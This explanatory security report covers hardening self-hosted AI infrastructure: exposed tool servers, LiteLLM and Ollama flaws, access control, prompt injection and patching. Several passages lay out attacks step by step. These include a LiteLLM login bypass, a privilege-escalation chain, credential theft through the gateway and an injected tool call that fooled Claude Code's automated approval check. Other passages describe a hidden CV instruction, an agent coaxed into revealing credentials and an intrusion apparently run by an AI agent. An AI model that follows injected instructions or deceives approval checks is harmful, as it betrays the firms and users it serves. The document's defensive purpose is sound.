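Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools, which are only a guide to what the tools do. It found 1,056 services that appeared to offer direct database queries and 687 that appeared to control the machine, for example by running commands. One server seemed to publish many API keys, but Censys thinks it was most likely a honeypot or a faked test system.

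Wiz's figures are a better guide to the likely harm because its researchers called some of the tools. About 42% of exposed servers returned real data and about 10% led to a sensitive system. Wiz also found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data, and about one in six of those environments (about 13% of the total) exposed at least one server. Without totals, readers cannot use these percentages to work out how many sensitive servers are on the internet.

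Earlier counts were smaller. Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that another company, Bitsight, found roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation. The methods differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

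Censys and Wiz also disagree about which protocol version the servers use. Wiz reports that nearly all used MCP's original version, which had no authentication rules. In Censys's data, 89.4% used the March 2025 version and only 8.3% used the original. The results probably differ because client and server agree on a version when they connect, so the version recorded depends partly on which one the scanner requests. An old version in a scan is therefore weak evidence that a server is out of date, and it does not show whether the server requires a login.

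### A login check that attackers could bypass

LiteLLM can pass requests to tool servers as well as to models. It normally requires a LiteLLM key, but a flaw (CVE-2026-59822) let callers reach the tools with a made-up key.

The security company Corgea traces the flaw to a header, a labelled field in a web request, that had two uses. It could contain either a LiteLLM key or an OAuth token for a tool server behind the gateway. LiteLLM could not check the tool server's token itself, so it had a rule for letting such tokens through. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), the faulty code worked as follows:

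1. A caller sent an invented token.
2. LiteLLM checked it as a LiteLLM key, and the check failed.
3. The code treated the value as a possible token for a tool server and replaced the failed result with an empty identity.
4. The request continued as if the caller had logged in.

An attacker could then list the gateway's tools, call them and reach the services connected to them. Tool servers that checked the token themselves should have rejected the invented one, but servers that relied on LiteLLM's check, or that LiteLLM logged in to with stored credentials, lacked that protection.

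*CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dated 8 July 2026, rates the flaw 8.2 under CVSS version 3 and 8.8 under version 4. Version 1.84.0 fixes it. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that on 2 September CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used against real systems.

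Administrators could easily have thought they were safe. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes a similar flaw in the same login check, which was fixed in version 1.81.16, but a firm that updated only to that version would still have been vulnerable to CVE-2026-59822. If the firm then tested its gateway by requesting the list of models with an invented key, the gateway would have refused the request, because CVE-2026-59822 affected only the address for tools.

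The flaw also complicates the case for putting all tool servers behind a gateway, because a fault in the gateway can expose every server at once. Dhamsania recommends a gateway for firms with more than a handful of tool servers, so that an administrator can set the same rules for all of them in one place. Tool servers that hold sensitive data are safer if they also check the user's token themselves.

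### Securing the example firm's tool server

Only the chat application currently needs the firm's tool server, and both run on the same machine. The administrator should close the tool server's port to the outside, as with Ollama and the gateway. The server should also require a random key from the chat application, so that other programs on the machine cannot call the tools. OAuth would add a login process with little benefit while the server has only one caller.

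Because the tool server was open to the internet, the administrator should also change the database password and check the records for unexplained changes. The new key does not limit what the chat application can do once it connects, so the database account still needs narrower rights.

If the sales staff later connect from their laptops, the firm should use OAuth through its login service. It should enter the approved clients in advance and turn self-registration off. The administrator can then test the setup from a laptop, using a tool that only reads harmless data except where the test needs another:

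| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Call the tool without a token | 401 |
| Call it with an invented token | 401 |
| Call it with an expired token | 401 |
| Call it with a valid token for a different tool server | 401 |
| Use a read-only token on a tool that changes a test record | 403 |
| Register a new client without logging in | Refused |
| Start a login without PKCE | Refused |
| Start a login with an unregistered redirect address | Refused |

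To check whether a server requires authentication, the administrator should try calling the tools as well as listing them, because some servers show the list to everyone but require a token for calls. If clients can also reach the tools through the gateway, the administrator should repeat the calls there.

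## Limiting what users, models and agents are allowed to do

The example firm's tool server now accepts requests only from the chat application, but its database account can still change and delete every table. The application's key identifies the source of a request, but not which employee asked, whether that employee may see the records, or whether the request originated in text the model had just read in a document. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in an *AI & Law* column for the South Korean outlet iNews24, writes that a valid login does not make the work that follows legitimate. A company also has to check that the account's actions are permitted.

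### The confused deputy

Suppose a trainee at the firm has no permission to delete customer records. The trainee asks the assistant to remove some duplicates, the model outputs a tool call, and the tool server deletes the records. The database allows it because the request comes from the tool server's account, which has permission to delete anything.

Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its broad rights induces it to use them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short article about an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes what went wrong. The compiler could write to the system's billing file,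 which ordinary users could not. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

The compiler had rights from both the user who ran it and the administrator who installed it, and it used the administrator's rights to carry out the user's request. In the slides' remedy, the user passes the compiler an open file instead of a file name. The user must open the file with their own rights, so a user who cannot write to the billing file cannot open it for writing and pass it to the compiler.

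The chat application can send the tool server a signed token identifying the employee who made the request. The tool server checks that employee's rights before it uses its own. The application has to send the token separately from the model's text. If the model instead filled in a field for the employee's name, anyone who could influence the model's output could choose the name.

### Why a prompt cannot hold an access rule

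A document can also confuse the deputy, even when no employee means harm. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiting system approve them for interview. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only read.

Developers often respond by writing a rule into the model's instructions, such as "never reveal salaries". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why such a rule is weak. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the rule, the question and the document as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes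 next. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for suspicious wording, but the NCSC points out that these methods all impose a distinction the technology does not make, and it calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the centre thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

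A rule that works most of the time is not enough against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts to get round a rule, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A model that resists 99.9% of attacks has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, as Wiz did with the agent that eventually revealed its cloud credentials. But if the model's database account has no permission to read the salary table, every attempt to read the table through that account fails.

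Instructions are still worth writing because they prevent many ordinary mistakes. But the firm has to assume that the model will sometimes output the wrong tool call, and limit what that call can do. Lee recommends restricting what data an assistant can reach and where it can send data, with separate permissions for viewing and changing, and for drafting and sending. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

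### Separating use, configuration and replacement

Staff and applications need to use a model. An administrator also needs to configure it, for example by creating keys or changing its instructions. Very few people need to replace it. Anyone who can replace it may be able to act with the application's privileges, as in the earlier example of the swapped "contracts" model.

Ollama has no login, so it cannot separate these roles, but a reverse proxy in front of it can. The proxy forwards requests to `/api/chat` and blocks requests to create, copy, delete or download models. The administrator does those jobs from the server itself. Ray's shared token cannot separate roles either, so two teams that should not access each other's work need separate clusters.

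LiteLLM does have roles. An ordinary user can call models and manage their own keys, an organisation administrator looks after one organisation, and a full administrator can do everything. In February 2026 Obsidian Security reported that an ordinary user could climb to the top in three steps:

1. **Create a key with extra rights.** A LiteLLM key can carry a list of permitted operations, which is meant to narrow what the key can do. LiteLLM saved whatever list the user supplied and then treated it as a grant, so the key could reach operations that the user's role excluded.
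2. **Change role.** One of those operations edits a user's account. LiteLLM checked that the account belonged to the caller but not which details the caller changed, and one of the details was the role.
3. **Run code.** A full administrator can make the gateway run code, either through a feature for custom filters or by registering a tool server that the gateway starts as a local program.

Obsidian Security scores the whole chain 9.9 out of 10. LiteLLM's developers fixed it in stages, and version 1.83.14, released on 25 April 2026, was the first with every fix. The code that edited accounts relied on an earlier check to admit only suitable callers, and that check relied on a list the caller had written.

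Other teams have also bypassed LiteLLM's roles. Zenity Labs describes a flaw that let a read-only account change settings reserved for administrators. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes how a restricted user could take control of the server in several versions. The team needed a different combination of flaws each time because patches had closed the earlier ones. Since three teams succeeded in one year, a firm should not rely on LiteLLM's roles alone to protect the server from someone with an ordinary key.

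The firm can easily add a second barrier by putting a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. The proxy passes on requests to models and refuses everything else, while administrators connect through an SSH tunnel. This would have blocked the first step of Obsidian Security's chain, since an ordinary user could no longer ask the gateway for a new key. The drawback is that staff must ask an administrator for a key.

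The third step works for anyone who is already an administrator, even with every patch installed. Obsidian Security regards this as a trade-off in LiteLLM's design rather than a bug, and advises firms to treat a gateway administrator as someone with access to the machine itself.

### Accounts for agents and permissions in document search

Suppose the firm adds a second agent that drafts renewal letters to customers. If it shares the assistant's account, the account needs the rights of both, so the assistant gains a permission to write letters, which it never uses. Nobody can tell from the logs which agent did what, and revoking the account after an incident stops both. Each agent should therefore have its own account, with a named employee responsible for it.

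When an agent works for a particular person, it should be able to do only what both it and that person are allowed to do. If the agent is allowed to read contracts and manuals, and an employee is allowed to read manuals and personnel files, the agent can read only manuals when working for that employee. An agent that runs overnight has no user whose permissions could limit it, so its own account needs even narrower permissions.

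Document search needs the same check, which is easy to omit. In the firm's file store, only the personnel department can open personnel files. The job that built the search index copied passages from every file but did not copy the permissions, and the application searches the index through one account that can read everything. Any employee who asks about a colleague's sick leave may therefore get an answer drawn from those files.

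To fix this, the firm labels each passage in the index with the groups that may read the original. When an employee asks a question, the application looks up that employee's groups from the login service and searches only the passages those groups may read. The model never receives the other passages, so no wording of the question can extract them.

The filter should apply during the search. If the application takes the ten closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, an employee who may read 30% of the index is left with three on average, assuming permitted passages are no closer to the question than others. This is safe but gives worse answers. Filtering after the model has written its answer is unsafe, because the model may already have paraphrased a forbidden passage.

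Permissions also change. When somebody leaves the personnel department, the login service may reflect it at once, but when a file's owner restricts access to that file, the index keeps the old permission until its next update. Saved answers can also leak information, so before the application reuses an answer for the next person with the same question, it has to check that both people may read the sources. The administrator can test these controls by putting an invented fact in a file that only the personnel department can open and then asking about it from a sales account.

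None of this works for documents that the firm has used to train a model. The weights do not record which facts came from which file, so the firm has to restrict the model to people who are allowed to read all its training documents.

### Outgoing connections and the cloud account

A gateway administrator can sometimes access more than the machine the gateway runs on, because companies often let a rented cloud machine use other parts of their cloud account. In Wiz's tests, a LiteLLM administrator could get the temporary credentials that the machine uses for this access. According to The Hacker News, an administrator can create a route that forwards requests to any address, and LiteLLM does not check whether the address is internal. Wiz created a route to the internal address that gives out the credentials and read the reply. A newer version of Amazon's credential service requires special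 headers as a safeguard, but Wiz got past it because LiteLLM can forward headers that the caller supplies.

This is the confused deputy again. The credential service trusts any program on the machine, and the gateway calls it for somebody elsewhere.

The demonstration requires administrator access, which was easy to get on gateways that still used the example master key. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using Wiz's method against a real deployment. Attackers want these credentials, though. Zenity Labs recorded 16 requests to its decoys that tried to reach the same internal address another way, by giving it as a model's location.

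LiteLLM has not fixed the behaviour because it treats administrators as trusted, and Wiz accepts that the feature arguably works as intended. The two disagree more sharply over a separate flaw, CVE-2026-59821. Wiz says it lets a logged-in caller run code with full rights inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM rates it 2.1 out of 10 because the caller already needs a powerful account. That view is reasonable for a small firm where one person runs both the gateway and the server. In a large company, a data team may run the gateway while another team controls the cloud account. The flaw then gives the data team's administrators, or anyone who steals their key, rights that nobody meant them to have. Expert Insights reports that Wiz wants companies to protect gateways as critical systems rather than as developers' tools.

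A firm can use a firewall rule to block the gateway from connecting to the internal credential address without waiting for a fix. If the gateway uses the machine's cloud permissions to call models, it needs that address, so the firm should instead limit those permissions to the models.

The same firewall can limit every program's outgoing connections to the ones it needs. In the example firm, the gateway needs to connect only to three providers and Ollama, and the tool server only to the customer database. Ollama needs no outgoing connections except, during an update, to the registry it downloads models from. With these limits, an intruder who takes over the tool server cannot easily send the customer records to an outside machine.

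These limits are worth having, but data can still leave through a permitted connection. An intruder might use their own account to upload records to an approved model provider, and a rule based on the provider's address would not prevent it. The credential-stealing code that Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded needed no outgoing connection.

### From a notebook to an internal database

In May 2026 Sysdig recorded an intruder who got from an exposed program to a database by using one credential to find the next (Clark, 2026, *AI agent at the wheel*). The program was Marimo, a notebook for writing and running Python code in a browser. A flaw in Marimo, CVE-2026-39987, gave strangers a command line on its server.

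| Time (UTC) | Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23 | Opened a command line on the notebook's server | An unpatched flaw |
| 18:24 | Began searching for credentials and found two cloud keys | Keys stored on the server |
| 19:26 | Retrieved a private login key from the cloud account's store of secrets | A cloud key that could read that secret |
| 19:30 | Logged in to the machine that guards the internal network | The private login key |
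| 19:31–19:32 | Copied the database | A database password in a file on that machine |

The first connection and the last query in this timeline are 69 minutes apart, although Clark gives the duration as under an hour. Most of the 69 minutes was waiting, and the steps from the first use of the cloud key to the last query took less than six minutes.

Clark concludes that an AI agent chose the later commands as it went along. One contained a note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do", and another requested a table called "credential" before anything on the machine had shown what the database was for. A carefully written script could have produced some of these signs individually. Either way, six minutes is too short for most firms to notice an intruder and respond, so the permissions have to stop the attack by themselves.

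Only the first step of the attack needed a software flaw. A data-analysis notebook rarely needs permission to read a login key for the internal network, and without that permission the attack would probably have ended at the cloud account. A database account that could read only a few tables would have reduced the loss at the last step.

Short-lived credentials might have helped too. The intruder first used a cloud key 48 minutes after leaving the notebook, so a key that expired after 15 minutes would no longer have worked. But an intruder who expected this could have finished the remaining steps within 15 minutes, or gone back to the notebook's server for a new key. Short lifetimes work best against the misuse of credentials that are left in backups and logs or that thieves resell. Restricting the key to requests from the server's own address would have been more effective here, because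 the intruder used Cloudflare's network as a relay and the requests for the secret came from eleven Cloudflare addresses.

### Human approval and the Binance theft

Some actions are hard to undo, such as deleting records, paying an invoice or sending a letter to a customer. For these, a program can hold the model's tool call until a person approves it. The approval screen should show the values in the tool call itself, such as the number of records or the recipient's address, because a model that has followed a malicious instruction may write a misleading summary. Each approval should cover a single action and expire if unused.

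The approval also has to reach the program by a path that the attacker does not control. Obsidian Security showed why in an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running in a mode where an automated check, rather than the developer, approves each tool call. Both the agent's traffic and the check passed through a LiteLLM gateway that the researchers had taken over. They replaced the model's reply with their own tool call and altered what the check received so that the call looked permitted. The researchers gained control of the developer's machine after the developer had typed only "hello".

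The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how much an attacker can do from employees' computers. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers posed as an employer and persuaded an engineer to download a malicious "assignment". On 20 October, they used an internal AI tool from that engineer's computer to take over two colleagues' computers. On one of these, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers. On 29 October, they used the token from the other colleague's computer to deploy a container and start a malicious script. The script targeted the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

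Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, which suggests that the old controls were inadequate. But neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains what the tool could do, or how the attackers got from it to the other computers. It may have had permission to run commands on staff machines, or may only have helped the attackers deliver more malware. The case is good evidence that an internal AI tool can become part of an attack, but it is little help in deciding which permission to remove.

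The deployment token is a clearer example of excessive privilege. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the causes in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Binance's account supports this, since one token from a laptop let the attackers run new code that could attack the signing service. Requiring a second engineer to approve deployments might have stopped the theft, but only if the approval needed a separate device. The attackers controlled two engineers' computers and could have requested the deployment on one and approved it on the other.

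### The example firm's blast radius

The blast radius of a credential is everything a thief can reach with it. To reduce it, the example firm makes four changes:

- The tool server's database account can only read the contracts table. In PostgreSQL, a common database, the command is `GRANT SELECT ON contracts TO assistant;`, run for a new account that has no other rights.
- The tool server checks the employee's token on every call.
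- The gateway moves to a small server of its own, where it runs without administrative rights or cloud permissions and can connect only to the three providers and Ollama. The link to Ollama now crosses a network, so it needs authentication.
- A proxy in front of the gateway lets the chat application call models and nothing else.

The table compares the firm before and after these changes, with the logins from the earlier sections in place in both cases. It assumes that the thief can connect to the service in question, for instance through malware on another of the firm's machines. It also assumes that, before the changes, the gateway ran an older version of LiteLLM and had administrative rights on the shared server.

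| Stolen credential | Reach before | Reach after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application's gateway key (an ordinary user key) | The assistant's models, up to $200 a day, and through Obsidian Security's chain everything in the next row | The assistant's models, up to $200 a day |
| Gateway administrator key | The provider keys, all prompts and replies, and the whole server, including the document index and the database password | The provider keys, up to each provider's spending limit; all prompts and replies; forged tool calls within the current employee's rights |
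| Tool server's database password | Every table, to read, change or delete | The contracts table, to read |

The administrator key remains the most dangerous of the three. An intruder who had it could read every conversation, and could also insert tool calls into each employee's session to gradually collect every contract that any employee is allowed to see. The firm should therefore give the key to one or two people and use it only for administration.

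Checking the employee's token does not help if somebody steals the database password, because the thief can then bypass the tool server. Only the database account's narrow rights limit the loss. In this example, the thief can leak contracts but cannot delete the database, so the customer records survive.

The administrator should test the result by using each credential as a thief would. Trying to delete a test record or read another table with the database password should fail. The proxy should also block any attempt to create a new key with the chat application's key.

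### What narrower privileges cost

An assistant that can read only the contracts table cannot tell a sales manager which customers with expiring contracts also have unpaid invoices. The firm can let it read the invoices table too, and often should, since permission to read a table is much less risky than permission to delete it. But somebody has to review each request. If that takes weeks, staff will copy the data into a spreadsheet and paste it into an outside chatbot, where the firm has no control over it.

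Tight restrictions most hinder people whose work is varied. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes on the Binance theft, considers developers' laptops among the hardest devices to lock down without harming the work. His view is based on experience rather than measurement, but it fits how coding agents work. A developer may ask an agent to install a library, run a test and change a configuration file within ten minutes, and nobody can list all the necessary permissions in advance. A disposable virtual machine, which Segal recommends for running unfamiliar code, suits this work better because the agent can do anything inside it while the firm keeps valuable credentials out.

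Approvals have a different cost, which the example firm can estimate. Its 50 employees ask 1,000 questions a day, and each question takes three tool calls. If every call needed approval:

- 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 approvals a day, or 60 for each employee
- 3,000 × 10 seconds = 8.3 hours of staff time a day

The loss of attention matters more than the lost time. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, an employee would see one about every 167 working days, after thousands of harmless requests. By then, few people would still be reading the requests. Automated checks like the one in Claude Code can examine every call equally thoroughly, but Obsidian Security's demonstration shows that an intruder in the right position can deceive them.

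The firm therefore gains more from asking for approval rarely. The assistant can read contracts without approval, since its account's permissions already limit the harm. A person approves each renewal letter before it goes out, perhaps 20 a day, which is few enough to read properly. Deletions need no approval if the tool only marks a record as deleted and a separate job removes it after 30 days. A mistaken or malicious deletion then takes a few minutes to reverse, and the assistant's account never needs permission to delete anything.

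## Patching the software that runs the model

The example firm has added logins and narrowed permissions, but it still runs the software versions installed on the first day, which may have flaws that attackers know about. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw in a given system. It closes when that system is running the fixed version, which may be weeks after the developer releases it.

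### The procedure

1. **List the components.** For each program in the inventory, the administrator records the exact version, where it runs and how to update it. The list includes the graphics driver and the Python libraries inside each program, which `pip freeze` prints. LiteLLM may appear twice, because developers also build it into their own programs as a library.
2. **Watch for advisories.** An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and names the versions that fix it. The administrator subscribes to each project's own security notices as well as to the KEV catalogue.
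3. **Triage.** For each flaw, the administrator checks whether the firm runs an affected version, who can reach it and whether attackers are already using the flaw. The answers set the deadline.
4. **Test.** The new version first runs on a copy of the service. It should answer a plain question, complete a tool call and refuse a request without a key. The administrator also compares costs, since the LiteLLM update that doubled some teams' bills in July gave correct answers.
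5. **Roll out in stages.** A few employees use the new version before everyone else does. The administrator keeps the old version and a backup of its database, because an update may change the database in ways that the old version cannot read.
6. **Confirm.** The administrator asks the running program for its version and repeats the login tests. With Docker, `docker restart` starts the old image again, so a container can stay out of date even after somebody has downloaded the new one.
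7. **Block the flaw if the fix has to wait.** A firewall rule, a proxy rule or a changed setting can close the route to the flaw. If none of these works, the firm should switch the service off. For an urgent flaw, this step comes before testing.

### Why AI software is awkward to update

New versions come out so often that few small firms have anyone who can read all the release notes. releasealert.dev's *BerriAI/litellm*, a page that tracks releases, counts about 1,420 for LiteLLM, or one every 17 hours, though many are test builds. BerriAI's *litellm 1.110.4* (2026), the developer's package page, dates that version 25 November. Version 1.83.7 came out on 19 April, so the middle number rose by 27 in 220 days, or about one every eight days.

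Developers guard against constant change by pinning, or specifying, an exact version, such as `litellm==1.83.7`, so that every installation is the same. A pin also keeps security fixes out until somebody changes it. Some firms use tools that propose these changes automatically, but the tools need predictable version names. According to LiteLLM's *v1.84.0*, the project dropped the ending "-stable" from its container versions with that release and asked users to update their pins. A tool that looked only for the old ending would have found nothing new after the 1.83 series, and might not have reported an error. Version 1.84.0 also fixed the login bypass for tool servers, which attackers were using by September.

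Keeping software pinned to an old version makes the eventual update larger. Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a proposed change in the US Defense Department's collection of approved container images, would take Ollama from version 0.12.11 to 0.24.0 in one step. By then, a fix for a critical flaw in 0.12.11 had been available for more than two months.

One of the skipped versions, 0.18.0, requires new drivers for AMD graphics chips. All the containers on a machine share its driver, so an administrator who updates Ollama may have to test every other program that uses the chip. Anyone who urgently needs the fix for that critical flaw can install 0.17.1, the first version with the fix, and change the driver later.

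Restarts are also more disruptive than with ordinary web software. An inference server has to reload the model's weights, and a training job may have been running for days. If the job saves its progress every four hours, a restart loses up to four hours of computing, so the best time to restart is just after a save. An administrator can avoid interrupting an inference server by starting the new version beside the old one, sending it all new requests, and stopping the old one once it has finished the requests it already has. This requires enough graphics memory for two copies of the model. A firm with a single graphics chip will usually have to accept a short outage at night.

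Inference servers also have to read complicated files. A model file in GGUF, the format Ollama uses, begins with a description of the weights that follow, including how many there are. If the server does not check this description against the rest of the file, a false number can make it read or reserve far too much memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes such a flaw in Ollama, in which a file of less than one kilobyte could crash the server. A model file from an unknown source can therefore do harm before the model generates any text.

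### LiteLLM: attacks within two days

When a request arrives, the LiteLLM gateway looks up the caller's key in its database. GitHub's *GHSA-R75F-5X8P-QVMC* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42208, explains that this lookup was vulnerable to SQL injection. Because the flaw was in the login check, an attacker who could reach the gateway did not need a valid key to read its database, including the provider keys, and might also be able to change it. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.

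Suppose a firm with a gateway open to the internet installed the fix on 12 May. The length of its exposure depends on where the count starts:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Version 1.83.7 fixes the flaw | 23 |
| 20 April | LiteLLM publishes an advisory in its own repository | 22 |
| 24 April | The advisory enters GitHub's global database | 18 |
| 26 April | Sysdig records the first attack | 16 |
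| 8 May | The CVE is published and enters the KEV catalogue | 4 |

The firm was open to attack for about 16 days after the first known attempt. The actual period may have been longer, since Sysdig sees only part of the internet's traffic and may have missed earlier attempts.

The first date comes from Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer) gives no date but confirms that LiteLLM released the fix before the advisory. Clark's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) gives the times of both advisories and of the attack. The first attempt came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory reached GitHub's global database, the "36 hours" in many headlines. By then, LiteLLM's own notice had been public for more than five days.

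A firm that subscribed to LiteLLM's repository therefore had almost four days' more warning than one that relied on the global database. A firm that waited for the CVE did not learn of the flaw until 12 days after the first attack. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, shows that CISA set a deadline of 11 May, three days after it added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. The firm in the example would have missed that deadline by a day.

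The attacker knew what to look for. According to Clark, the first requests went straight to the three database tables that hold the gateway's own keys, the provider keys and the settings. Sysdig did not see anyone use stolen keys afterwards, so only an attempted theft is confirmed.

Updating the software does not protect keys that somebody has already copied. Clark advises anyone who had an affected gateway on the internet to treat it as compromised, replace every key in it and check the providers' bills for unfamiliar use. Dholakia and Jaffer recommend searching the database query history for signs of the attack.

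A firm that couldn't update LiteLLM could instead have used a setting given in GitHub's advisory, `disable_error_logs: true`. The attack reached the faulty query through LiteLLM's error handling, and the setting blocks that route, so turning it on would have ended the firm's exposure window. The firm would have had fewer error records while the setting was on.

Dholakia and Jaffer recommended version 1.83.10, although any version from 1.83.7 onward fixes this flaw. The chain of flaws that let ordinary users become administrators is not fully fixed until 1.83.14. The version in an advisory is thus the minimum for one flaw, and an administrator should check whether a later version fixes others.

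### Ollama: a fix without a warning

The critical flaw in Ollama 0.12.11, CVE-2026-7482, was in how the server read model files. An attacker could upload a file that declared more data than it contained. While converting it, Ollama read past the end of the file into other parts of the server's memory and saved what it found there in a new model. The attacker could then make Ollama upload that model elsewhere. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the memory could include users' prompts, models' instructions and the server's settings. If the server had no login in front of it, the attacker could do all this without a password.

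Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February. Ollama shared a fix on 25 February, and version 0.17.1 contains it. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) gives the release date as 24 February, but time zones might explain the difference.

Operators had little reason to install Ollama 0.17.1. Its release notes, which Iron Bank's proposal reproduces, list support for a new model family, lower memory use on Apple computers and a setting to turn off automatic downloads, but no security fix. Cyera had warned Ollama about this on 26 February, because users who don't know that a release fixes a serious flaw have no reason to hurry.

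There was no CVE either. Cyera asked MITRE, which runs the CVE system, for a number on 2 March and again on 26 March. After almost two months, it turned to Echo, which can also issue CVEs, and got a number within two days. Cyera says the CVE was published on 1 May, but the official record from MITRE (2026) gives 4 May. The record is the better evidence, particularly since Cyera's timeline also has an entry for 29 February, which did not exist in 2026. The CVE therefore came 65 days after the fix by Cyera's account and 68 days after it by the official record.

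Hartmann points out that scanners that rely on the US database had nothing to report for about two months. Ollama's code is public, so during that time an attacker could have studied the change and worked out what it fixed. There is no sign that anyone did, and an assessment CISA added to the record on 4 May lists no known exploitation.

Updating everything once a month would have helped more here than reacting faster to advisories. A firm that updated monthly would have installed the fix by about 27 March, five weeks before the CVE came out, without knowing that the fix was important.

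Automatic updates did not completely solve the problem. According to the notes for version 0.17.4, users of 0.17.1 would not receive it automatically and had to download it themselves. Those users already had the fix for this flaw, but any who never noticed the warning may have missed later fixes.

For servers that could not be updated, the record lists three temporary measures: listening only on the local address, requiring a login to create or upload models, and restricting outgoing connections. The example firm already had two of these. Its Ollama server accepts requests only from the gateway and can connect only to the registry it downloads models from.

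### How far behind real servers are

Censys's 2026 report measured the delay for n8n, the automation tool that makes up the largest part of its count of exposed AI software. Censys could read the version on 89% of the 113,926 exposed n8n servers. According to Hinton, 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw, meaning one that somebody disclosed between December 2025 and May 2026 and that scores 9.0 or higher:

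113,926 × 0.89 × 0.76 ≈ 77,000 servers

Even if every server with a hidden version were up to date, 68% of all exposed n8n servers would be affected. Some of the flaws work only with particular settings, but excluding them lowers the share among servers with a visible version only to 75.9%. Owners may have blocked a flaw in some way that the version number doesn't reflect, but 67% of the servers had no proxy in front of n8n's port, so many owners had no obvious place for such a block.

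The median server was 103 releases behind, a delay of about four months, since n8n publishes about 26 releases a month. That is too long for a program with more than 80 new vulnerabilities in about nine months. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reports that nearly 60,000 servers were still missing the fix for a single flaw that lets a stranger take over the server.

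Owners upgrade software faster when they learn of a danger. Censys tracked servers running Cleo's file-transfer software, which is not an AI product. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the servers were upgraded each month. The monthly rate rose to 38.4% after a critical flaw was disclosed. By January, after a second fix and reports of attacks, 63% had been upgraded.

If every server were equally likely to upgrade in any given month, the time for half of them to do so would be:

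- at 1.9% a month: ln 0.5 / ln 0.981 = 36 months
- at 38.4% a month: ln 0.5 / ln 0.616 = 1.4 months

Some owners never upgrade. Censys also tracked three other products, and over two and a half years the share of servers running the oldest versions of each of the four changed by about one percentage point or less. Many of these machines may have no owner who reads advisories. Part of the increase for Cleo came after attacks had started, which was too late for some firms. The criminal group Clop later said it had used the flaw against several organisations.

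### Deciding what to fix first

No firm can treat every new flaw as an emergency. The French technology site Clubic reported that the number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, which would be roughly 1,400 of these. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new vulnerabilities with severity scores of 7.0 or higher in the second quarter alone, or 94 a day.

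A firm can use its component list to rule out most of the year's vulnerabilities, because it can ignore flaws in software it does not run. Suppose 300 vulnerabilities affect the firm's components, and each emergency update takes half a working day. Treating all 300 as emergencies would take 150 working days. If the 1.4% average applied, attackers would use about four of them, and emergency updates for those would take two days.

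It is hard to know which four. A severity score alone is a poor guide, since far more than 1.4% of vulnerabilities score 7.0 or higher. The average is also misleading for programs that strangers can reach. Langflow, which is used to assemble AI applications, had 18 CVEs between 2024 and 2026, and Censys found four of them in the KEV catalogue. That is 22%, or about 16 times VulnCheck's average. Four is a small number, and VulnCheck may define exploitation differently from CISA, but a firm with a Langflow server on the internet should not assume that its risk is 1.4%.

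The KEV catalogue helps, but it can be late. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a serious flaw's publication to its listing in the catalogue fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. Attackers can be faster. Clark told SC Media (2026) that they took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 but now need only hours, partly because AI helps them analyse vulnerabilities. In the LiteLLM case, which was only part of his evidence, the KEV entry came 12 days after the first attack.

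The firm can use these deadlines:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw | Block it the same day and update as soon as a short test passes |
| Strangers can reach the program and need no login to exploit the flaw | The same |
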